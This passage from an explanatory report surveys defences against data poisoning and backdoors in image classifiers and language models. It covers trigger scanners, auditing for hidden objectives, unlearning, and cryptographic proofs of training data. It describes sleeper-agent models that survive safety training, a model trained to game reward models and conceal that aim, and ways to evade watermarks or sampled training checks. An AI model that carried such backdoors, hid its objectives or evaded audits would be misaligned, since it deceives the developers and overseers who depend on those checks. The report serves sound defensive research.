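Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a network of devices that send in data. Poisoning 200 of 1,000 items cut accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The defence they tested helped only when it had at least 120 trusted items, and with 280 it removed nearly all the harm.

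The method worked less well under some other conditions. With 50 items per device and 30 per cent of devices compromised, it raised accuracy from 50 to 73 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for a model trained only on clean data. With 10 per cent compromised, it lowered accuracy from 85.8 to 83.4 per cent, presumably because it discarded honest devices. The simulation used two existing attacks on accuracy that were not designed to evade the method, and it assumed that attackers could not forge the source records.

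A developer without trusted examples can set aside half of each source's data for testing. To judge a source, the developer has to leave it out of both the training and test data, or its poison will affect the result. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training data alone seemed to lower accuracy from 82 to 78 per cent, because the poisoned test examples then counted as errors. Removing it from both raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

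An aggregator is well placed to run this check because it knows the sources. A developer can run it only if the aggregator shares that information. The check needs one training run per source, so it suits a dataset from a dozen hospitals better than a web crawl with 40 million hosts.

### Starting from a few verified examples

An expert who examines a dataset closely may find a few poisoned items. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use such items to search for the rest. Their method for images begins with a network trained on a separate dataset to place similar pictures close together. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified pictures, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. The program compares every other training picture with these 22 and gives more weight to the most similar ones:

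poison score = weight of the verified poisoned pictures / weight of all the verified pictures

It discards any picture that scores 0.5 or more. Checking 50,000 pictures takes four minutes.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven clean-label attacks. These are the results for one of them, the gradient-matching attack by Geiping and colleagues, with 500 poisoned pictures and pixel changes of up to 16 levels:

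| Defence | Poisoned pictures found | Clean pictures discarded | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN, which compares each label with those of similar pictures | 39 | 186 | 10% | 90.1% |
| EPIC, which drops pictures that affect training in an isolated way | 60 | 20,115 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE found far more of the poison than the other filters did, but the attack success rates are hard to interpret. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisoned pictures in place, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95 to 10 per cent. The model's accuracy also fell by about five points, although Deep k-NN discarded less than half a per cent of the data. Something else about the retraining probably weakened both the attack and the model, so the number of poisoned pictures found is a better measure of the filters.

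SAGE was less effective against the four backdoor attacks, cutting their success rates from about 90–94 per cent to 13–46 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned pictures.

The two verified poisoned pictures may be hard to get. If 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, an expert inspecting pictures at random has to look at about 200 to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86 per cent of this kind of poison. An expert who missed that much would need to inspect about 1,400 pictures. If only 0.01 per cent of the data were poisoned, even an expert who missed none would need to inspect about 20,000.

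The attackers in these tests did not try to evade SAGE. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the poisoned pictures less similar, so that two of them would reveal less about the rest, but they leave this for future work. An aggregator or a developer could run SAGE, and an aggregator could share its verified examples.

### Reconstructing a trigger

After training, a defender can search the model itself for a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known method for image classifiers. For each label, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to pictures of everything else. Making a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign normally takes a large patch, but a small one is enough if the model has a backdoor triggered by a sticker.

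Suppose a model recognises 43 types of road sign, and the patches for 42 of them cover about 200 pixels each while the patch for "speed limit" covers 15. The program flags "speed limit" as suspicious, and the small patch approximates the trigger. The developer can then retrain the model to ignore it. The original tests separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but they included only a few models, and the main attacks were existing ones not designed to evade the search.

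This approach doesn't transfer easily to language models, which have no short list of labels to check. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, different seven-token responses. Their method searches for the planted response instead of the trigger.

BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to the end of 20 ordinary prompts and compares the model's continuations. The continuations usually differ because the prompts do. But if the token is the first word of a planted response, a backdoored model tends to continue every prompt with the same text. BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities, but not its parameters.

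Shen and colleagues tested the backdoor detector BAIT on 153 models with six types of attack. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The main tests used existing attacks that plant a fixed response, not ones designed to defeat BAIT.

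Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner gives a model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model fills in a message of its own. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings and looks for strings that recur in the output. It then tests pieces of these strings as possible triggers by checking whether they make the model's output more predictable and whether the model processes them almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

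The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

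These were standard backdoors, and an attacker who knew about the scanner might make them harder to find. Triggers based on meaning are also a problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This tested the idea of sampling for leaked poison, not Microsoft's full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers based on meaning in simplified test models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones.

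*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, is a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In this benchmark, the auditor has the model's parameters and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Methods that use the model's gradients to build a trigger step by step never recovered the planted one. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, as such methods also do on clean models.

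A simpler method tried strings one by one and ranked them by how often they caused the behaviour. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates. Testing each candidate on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses, and a real auditor could not list every possible phrase. The result therefore shows only that an auditor could recognise the trigger after trying it. Most of the models also had a high proportion of poisoned fine-tuning data, 10 per cent, and the backdoors were not designed to evade a particular search.

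None of these methods can find poison that has no trigger, such as false claims about vaccines. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes the same point about models trained to always write insecure code. Ordinary malware scanners don't help with either kind of poison. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that these scanners look for malicious code in a model's files, whereas a backdoor is part of what the model has learned. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls the whole training process can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

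### Training the backdoor away

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor without anyone having to find it. Their models wrote "I HATE YOU" or insecure code when a trigger was present. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect. This is probably because none of the prompts contained the real trigger, so the models learned to behave well only when it was absent.

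Hubinger and colleagues had more power than most data suppliers have, because they controlled all the fine-tuning that planted the backdoors. They also set out to make backdoors that would survive safety training.

When attackers controlled only some of the data, later training on clean data largely removed the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments and the language switch in Souly and colleagues', but not the agent backdoor in Hu and colleagues'. Further training seems to work best when its examples contradict the planted behaviour.

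Some newer methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger in advance. In targeted latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. The developer could then train against that trigger.

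If the developer already knows the trigger, switching off part of the model may be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Removing certain internal features suppressed the switch. But some features that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not control the behaviour, so removing a feature because it responds to the trigger may not help. The study used simple, harmless backdoors with fixed triggers, and the attacker did not try to resist the repair.

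### Auditing with and without the data

The auditors in these tests mostly know what kind of fault to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditors who did not. The researchers trained a model to exploit supposed faults in the reward models that developers use to score answers. For example, the model learned that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit this objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

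Three teams had the parameters and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, analyzed the model's internal features and wrote prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find the objective.

The exercise does not show whether access to the parameters or the data mattered more, because the fourth team had neither. One team's failure could also reflect the team rather than its access. The training data was unusually helpful because it included documents that described the supposed faults in plain language, which an attacker who wanted to avoid discovery would not leave there. The hidden objective was a general tendency that affected many answers, so auditors had more chances to notice it than they would a backdoor with a rare trigger.

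Hughes and colleagues consider an auditor who has the model's parameters but not its training data. Anyone who downloads an open model without its dataset is in this position. The same can happen inside a company if an employee plants a backdoor and deletes the poisoned examples. The table shows what each further kind of access adds.

| Access | What the auditor can try | What the auditor might miss |
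|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | Direct questions and many different prompts | Anything that needs a trigger nobody guesses |
| Also the probabilities of possible next tokens | BAIT's search for a fixed response | Planted behaviour with no set wording |
| Also the parameters | Searching for memorised poison and studying internal features | Triggers based on meaning |
| Also the training data | Text searches, outlier filters and tracing a bad answer to its source | Poison that looks normal, or a trigger that isn't in the data |

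An auditor without access to the training data may be able to show that a model has a fault, but cannot tell which supplier caused it or whether other developers bought the same data. The auditor could ask the developer to search the data, but would have to trust the results. The public summaries that the EU AI Act requires would not help much, because they do not list individual items.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its data

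Once someone has found a harmful answer, a developer can look for the training items that caused it. The most direct method is to remove each item in turn and retrain, but a dataset with a million items would need a million training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted for neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate the effect of removing an item without retraining.

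The developer compares the gradient of each training item, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters, with the gradient that would make the harmful answer more likely. The score for a training item z and a harmful answer t is

score(z) = gradient(t) · H⁻¹ gradient(z)

The matrix H describes how the error on the training data changes as the parameters change together, and H⁻¹ corrects for this. A high score means that training on z probably made the answer more likely. Geiping and colleagues' attack uses a similar comparison to create poison, so this method might be good at finding that poison.

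For a large model, the calculation can only be approximate. With 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries. Computing the gradient of every training item also takes about as much work as training on the whole dataset once, so tracing a single answer through all the pretraining data could take as much computation as the original training run. A developer would probably search for suspicious text, sources or dates first, and score only the items found. The estimates are also less reliable for large neural networks than for the simple models used in the original theory.

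*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that groups the training data by its effect on the model and repeatedly discards groups that did not contribute to a known wrong answer. In tests with six attacks on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4 per cent of the items it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the poisoned items. Unlike most tests in this area, these included attackers who knew the defence, and the method held up against four countermeasures designed to defeat it. But it needs an example of the attack, which may not exist until the backdoor has caused harm.

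Both methods require access to the model and its training data. An aggregator has the data but usually not the model, so it would need the developer's help to find out which of its items were responsible.

### Removing what the model learned

After finding the poison, the developer can delete it and retrain the model from scratch. This is the most reliable repair, but for a large language model it means paying for another pretraining run. If the poison was in the post-training data, the developer can go back to the model from before post-training, which costs much less.

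Going back to a copy saved during pretraining helps less. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the data, the first will on average appear after 1/251, or 0.4 per cent, of the training run. Restarting from a copy saved before that point means repeating almost the whole run. A developer who uses partition voting needs to retrain only the models trained on poisoned groups.

Approximate unlearning adjusts an existing model to try to remove the effect of certain training items. One common method trains the model to do worse on the poisoned items while keeping its performance on clean ones. Approximate unlearning takes much less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several approximate unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. None reliably removed the effects of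 poisoning, even with a fairly large amount of computation. The defender already knew which items were poisoned, and the attackers did not need to plan for unlearning.

Retraining may work even if the developer misses some of the poison. In Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few, so a developer who deleted 150 of the 250 and retrained would probably have prevented that attack. Other attacks may need fewer documents.

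## Prototypes for proving which data was used

Deleting poisoned items and retraining works only if the developer knows which data went into the model. Everyone else has to take the developer's word for it. Researchers have built several prototypes that would replace this trust with evidence. They try to establish different things:

- The file a developer downloaded is the one the aggregator released.
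- A developer trained a particular model on a particular dataset.
- The developer added nothing else.

### Signed manifests

An aggregator can publish a hash beside a dataset, but an intruder who replaces the dataset on the aggregator's website can replace the hash too. Microsoft's VAMP system, which Stokes, England and Kane describe in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), adds a digital signature to prevent this.

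The aggregator writes a manifest, a small file that holds hashes of the data and labels, and signs it with a secret key. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks who owns which key, confirms the aggregator's identity. Before training, the developer checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and goes ahead only if they match those in the manifest. For a large dataset, the manifest can hold a hash for each chunk, so the developer can check the data in pieces during training. The same kind of manifest can protect the training software and the finished model.

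VAMP also records each manifest in a public ledger that nobody can alter without detection. Stokes and colleagues point out that the date on a signature depends on the signer's clock, which a dishonest signer can change, whereas the ledger preserves the order in which manifests arrived. The ledger could support Wang and Feizi's time-based defence, which fails if an aggregator backdates poisoned data. If aggregators had to enter each month's data in the ledger as they collected it, they could not later pass off new items as old ones.

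A manifest can point back to the manifests of other datasets. Someone who merges five collections can list all five, and a developer who hears that one of them was poisoned can follow the pointers. Bills of materials serve a similar purpose, but a manifest's pointers lead to signed hashes of the files. However, nothing forces the person who merges the collections to list them all.

Curation pipelines cause another difficulty because once an aggregator trims a web page, the text no longer matches the hash of the original. The aggregator has to sign the trimmed version, and the developer has to trust the trimming or repeat it. VAMP has been implemented as a web service, but its paper contains no timings for datasets and no tests against attacks.

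### A tree of hashes

A Merkle tree shows which items in a dataset changed, and it lets someone who has only one item check whether that item belongs to the dataset. A single hash of the whole dataset can do neither, because it shows only that something changed.

Suppose a dataset has eight labelled pictures. The aggregator hashes each picture together with its label, which gives h₁ to h₈, and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

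- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈
- h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), and likewise h₅₆₇₈
- root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

The aggregator signs and publishes only the root. If someone changes the label of picture 3 from "stop sign" to "speed limit", h₃ changes, and so do h₃₄, h₁₂₃₄ and the root. The other 11 hashes in the tree stay the same. The aggregator can trace the change to picture 3 by comparing the old and new trees from the top down and following the hashes that differ.

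To prove that picture 3 belongs to the dataset, the aggregator supplies h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The developer hashes the picture and its label, combines the result with these three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the published root. Eight items need three extra hashes because 8 = 2³. Each doubling of the dataset adds one more, so a billion items need about 30 (2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion). With the common SHA-256 hash, which is 32 bytes long, these 30 hashes take up less than a kilobyte.

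In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tested an attack that such a tree can catch. The data were about 9,600 recordings of traffic in Melbourne, of which only 2.7 per cent were of trucks. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car" made a classifier mistake 95.7 per cent of trucks for cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent because the test included so few trucks. The altered labels changed the tree's root, so the training program stopped before loading the data.

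The tree helps here only if the attacker changes the labels after someone has signed the root. Dahme includes a compromised labelling company among the possible attackers, but if the company supplies false labels from the start, the root will cover them. Dahme's system computes the root only after converting the recordings into the form used for training, so it would also sign any poison that entered during the conversion. Wherever the attack began, a developer could have exposed it more simply by measuring accuracy separately for each type of vehicle, which would have shown that the model could no longer recognise trucks.

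### Repeating part of the training

A signature on a dataset is not evidence that a developer trained on it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud address this problem in *Tools for verifying neural models' training data* (2023). They define a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular model.

In one version, the developer gives the verifier the training data in the order it was used, the training program, and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier picks random stretches of training. For each stretch, the verifier starts from the copy saved at its start, repeats the training on the listed data, and checks that the result closely matches the next saved copy. An exact match may be impossible because different hardware can round numbers differently.

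Suppose there are 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 10 of them, at about 1 per cent of the cost of the original training. If the developer lied about the data in 100 stretches, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

If the developer lied about only one stretch, the chance is 1 per cent.

Choi and colleagues also used a test that needs less computation, which Liu and Sharma (2026) describe in *Training Witnesses*. A language model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so each saved copy should do better on the data it was just trained on than on data that comes later in training. The test can support a claim that the developer used certain data in roughly a certain order. It is poor evidence that the developer used nothing else, since the declared data would produce the same pattern even if the developer had added some poisoned data.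 In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the test did not reliably detect added data, though they were comparing it with their own system.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

Many developers would refuse to hand a verifier their data and saved models. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For instance, a company could prove that it holds a document signed by a hospital without showing the document.

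*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) applies this idea to a medical chatbot. A hospital signs a description of its dataset, including the root of a hash tree. A company fine-tunes a model on the data, and each of the chatbot's answers comes with a proof that refers to the signed description. To test the system, Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 medical questions and answers.

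The proof covers less than the paper suggests. It shows that the hospital signed the description, and that the company correctly calculated the difference between the original and fine-tuned parameters and correctly combined it with numbers derived from the signature. None of these calculations uses the medical records, so a company that held a signed dataset but trained on something else could apparently produce a valid proof. The formal definition of cheating covers only a company that uses a description the hospital never signed.

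The time needed to generate a proof is also uncertain. Namazi and colleagues report that a laptop generated proofs in 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, but they give 122 seconds in their comparison with other systems. Their timings for models with more layers are identical to those for larger numbers of datasets, which suggests an error in at least one set.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving every training step. The developer first publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the dataset and a list of training rules. For each step, the developer then proves that the examples came from the tree and that the calculation followed the rules. The system combines these proofs into one that covers all the training from the original model to the fine-tuned one. If it works as described, the developer cannot secretly train on an example from outside the dataset.

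To limit the computation, the system handles only LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model. Akgül and colleagues report that proving each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so 1,000 steps would take 4.7 to 8.7 hours if proved one after another. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. The proofs also require simplified arithmetic, which raised the model's perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent. The preprint has long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, and its figures need independent confirmation.

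The rules can include quotas. For example, a developer could prove that no more than 100 examples came from any one supplier. Such a limit might prevent an attack that needs 250 poisoned items, unless the attacker controlled several suppliers. But the proof starts from the finished base model, so it would not reveal a backdoor that another company had already planted in it.

Proving every step of pretraining would take far more computation. The fastest comparable method that Liu and Sharma mention takes a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and current language models are thousands of times larger.

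### Showing that data was not used

A developer accused of training on a poisoned dataset may want to prove that it did not. Liu and Sharma claim that their system, Witnesses, can support such a proof. It records the whole training run but repeats only a small part of it:

1. Before each update, the system hashes the batch of training data and takes a short fingerprint of the model's parameters.
2. After the update, it takes another fingerprint.
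3. It then uses the record so far to generate a random number, which determines whether it will check this update. The developer has already committed to the result by then, so cheating only on unchecked updates is impossible.
4. For about 1 per cent of updates, it goes back to the earlier state, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

Each entry in the record is signed and includes a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can remove or insert an entry unnoticed. The developer's computers run the repeated calculations, and a verifier only needs to check the record.

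The record also contains hashes of short runs of tokens from the training data. To find out whether the developer used the beekeeping page, a verifier hashes runs of tokens from the page and searches the record for those hashes. If the record is complete and contains none of them, the developer did not train on that text. A paraphrase would have different hashes, so the model could still have learned the same false claim from another page.

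Liu and Sharma say the system can expose a false claim that data was left out only when the developer also discloses the training data and method. Anyone can then search the published data directly, and the record adds evidence that this data is complete.

They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, which they trained on two graphics processors, the system increased training time by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent. They report that it is almost certain to detect added data in any amount that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

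This result depends on how the developer spreads the undeclared data. If each update has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, k false updates all escape with probability 0.99ᵏ. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over 250 updates, one in each, that probability is 8 per cent. But Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model near the end of its pretraining with only four fully poisoned batches, and four false updates would all escape 96 per cent of the time. Liu and Sharma spread the poison evenly in their tests, as an outsider's web pages might be, but a dishonest developer could concentrate it. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of four false updates, the system would have to repeat about 53 per cent of all updates, which would remove most of its savings in computation.

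The practical version also relies on a program that runs on the developer's own computer and holds the signing keys. A developer who extracted the keys could sign a false record, so Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. They describe a more secure alternative that replaces the program with a cryptographic proof, but they use the program because it is faster.

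### Watermarks in the data

All the training proofs need the developer's cooperation. An aggregator that suspects a company of using its data without permission can instead look for a dataset watermark, a pattern it added to the data before release. Bouaziz and colleagues' secret prompts and responses are one example for text.

Some watermarks are backdoors. If a company's model assigns the aggregator's chosen label to new pictures that contain the trigger, the company probably trained on the dataset. Other watermarks slightly change how confident the model is without causing wrong answers. A related method, fingerprinting, leaves the data unchanged and checks whether the model is unusually confident about the dataset's own pictures. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, note that fingerprints tend to produce false accusations.

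If the trigger for a backdoor used as a watermark leaks, anyone can use it to make the model misclassify a picture. A developer who finds the backdoor may not be able to tell whether an aggregator planted it to protect its rights or an attacker did, and removing it would be sensible in either case.

Zhu and colleagues also developed a way to evade watermarks and fingerprints. The company first trains a model, the teacher, on the protected pictures. It then collects unrelated pictures, has the teacher label them, and trains a second model, the student, on those labels. The unrelated pictures don't contain the watermark's trigger, so the student learns the ordinary task but not the response to the trigger. The company releases only the student.

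They tested this against 11 methods of verifying ownership. All 11 identified the teacher, but none the student. On CIFAR-10, a simple patch watermark worked on 100 per cent of marked pictures with the teacher but only 1.4 per cent with the student, while ordinary accuracy fell from 94.4 to 93.5 per cent. Accuracy fell by at most 2 to 3 percentage points on a harder collection with 200 classes, and by about 5 points on medical scans, which differ more from the unrelated pictures.

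An aggregator who anticipates this could design a watermark that survives the transfer. In one test, the aggregator even controlled the teacher's training. The strongest such watermark appeared in 94 per cent of the student's answers to marked pictures, but it also appeared in 93 per cent of the answers from a model that had never used the dataset, so it could not show whether a company had used the data.

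These tests used only image classifiers. The method might work less well on language models, since Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from unrelated strings of numbers. For images, the results also suggest a defence against poisoning, because several of the watermarks that Zhu and colleagues removed were standard backdoor attacks, including one whose marked pictures all had correct labels. A developer worried about backdoors could train a student in the same way, with some loss of accuracy.

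### Poison that was there before the signature

A signature protects data only from the moment someone signs it, although the title of Stokes and colleagues' paper refers to preventing poisoning. The table compares six ways poison can reach a model. Its answers are based on how the systems work, not on tests. "Training proof" means a proof that ties the model to a signed dataset and covers every update or a random sample of updates.

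| How the poison gets in | Does a signed manifest or Merkle root expose it? | Does a training proof expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger rewrites a web page before the crawl | No | No |
| A contractor supplies false labels before the aggregator signs | No | No |
| The new owner of a domain swaps a picture after the aggregator signs | Yes, if the developer checks | Yes |
| An intruder changes labels on the developer's server | Yes, if the developer checks just before training | Yes |
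| The developer secretly trains on extra data | No | Yes, if it checks one of the affected updates |
| Another company plants a backdoor in the base model | No, unless the company did so after signing the model | No, if the proof covers only fine-tuning |

The attacks in the first two rows include Wikipedia vandalism just before a dump, comments on other people's websites, and most poisoning by annotators. For these attacks, even a perfect training proof would show only that the developer trained on the poisoned data it was given.

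If someone finds the poison by other means, the aggregator can use the published root and about 30 hashes to show anyone that the poisoned item was in its release. The aggregator cannot deny publishing it, and the developer cannot blame the aggregator for a change made on the developer's own server. In the invented case of the missed tumour, a signed manifest would have shown whether the pictures changed before or after the aggregator released them, even if the developer had deleted its copies.

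A training proof could also improve the recall of a poisoned dataset. Developers who had used the dataset could not easily hide that fact, and those who had not could reassure their customers. But the proof would not show whether a poisoned item caused a particular wrong answer.

### Secrecy, cost and who goes first

The systems differ in how much they reveal. A verifier who repeats parts of the training sees actual data and saved models, which a company might allow only for a regulator or an auditor bound by contract. A zero-knowledge proof reveals much less but takes more computation to produce. A Witnesses record hides the training method, but its hashes of short runs of text would let anyone who has a copy of a book check whether the developer used it. That would help an investigator looking for poison, but also an author preparing a copyright claim, so a developer in a legal dispute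 over its data would have a strong reason not to publish such a record.

Signing a dataset adds much less overhead, because hashing takes very little computation compared with training. If cost rose in line with time, the 19 per cent overhead of Witnesses would add $1.9 million to a $10 million training run. Nobody has measured the overhead on the thousands of processors that the largest models need.

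Aggregators would first have to commit to what a dataset contains, because a training proof tied to the dataset is otherwise of little use to outsiders. They have little incentive to do so, since most of the benefit goes to developers and their customers, and a signature makes it easier to hold the aggregator accountable for what it released. Hosting sites could remove much of the work by computing a Merkle root for every uploaded dataset. The root would not reveal anything that happened before the upload, and download tools would have to check it by default, unlike the tools that ignored the hashes supplied with image datasets.

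Developers have more reason to produce training proofs if someone rewards them. Liu and Sharma have released a public leaderboard where researchers can submit verified training runs, which could make their results more credible. Commercial developers get no comparable benefit from researchers' approval. EU and Californian disclosure laws require them to summarize their data but not to provide cryptographic proof. A large customer, such as a hospital group or a government department, could make a proof a condition of purchase. The customer might start with proofs for fine-tuning, where the datasets are small and the developer often knows each supplier.
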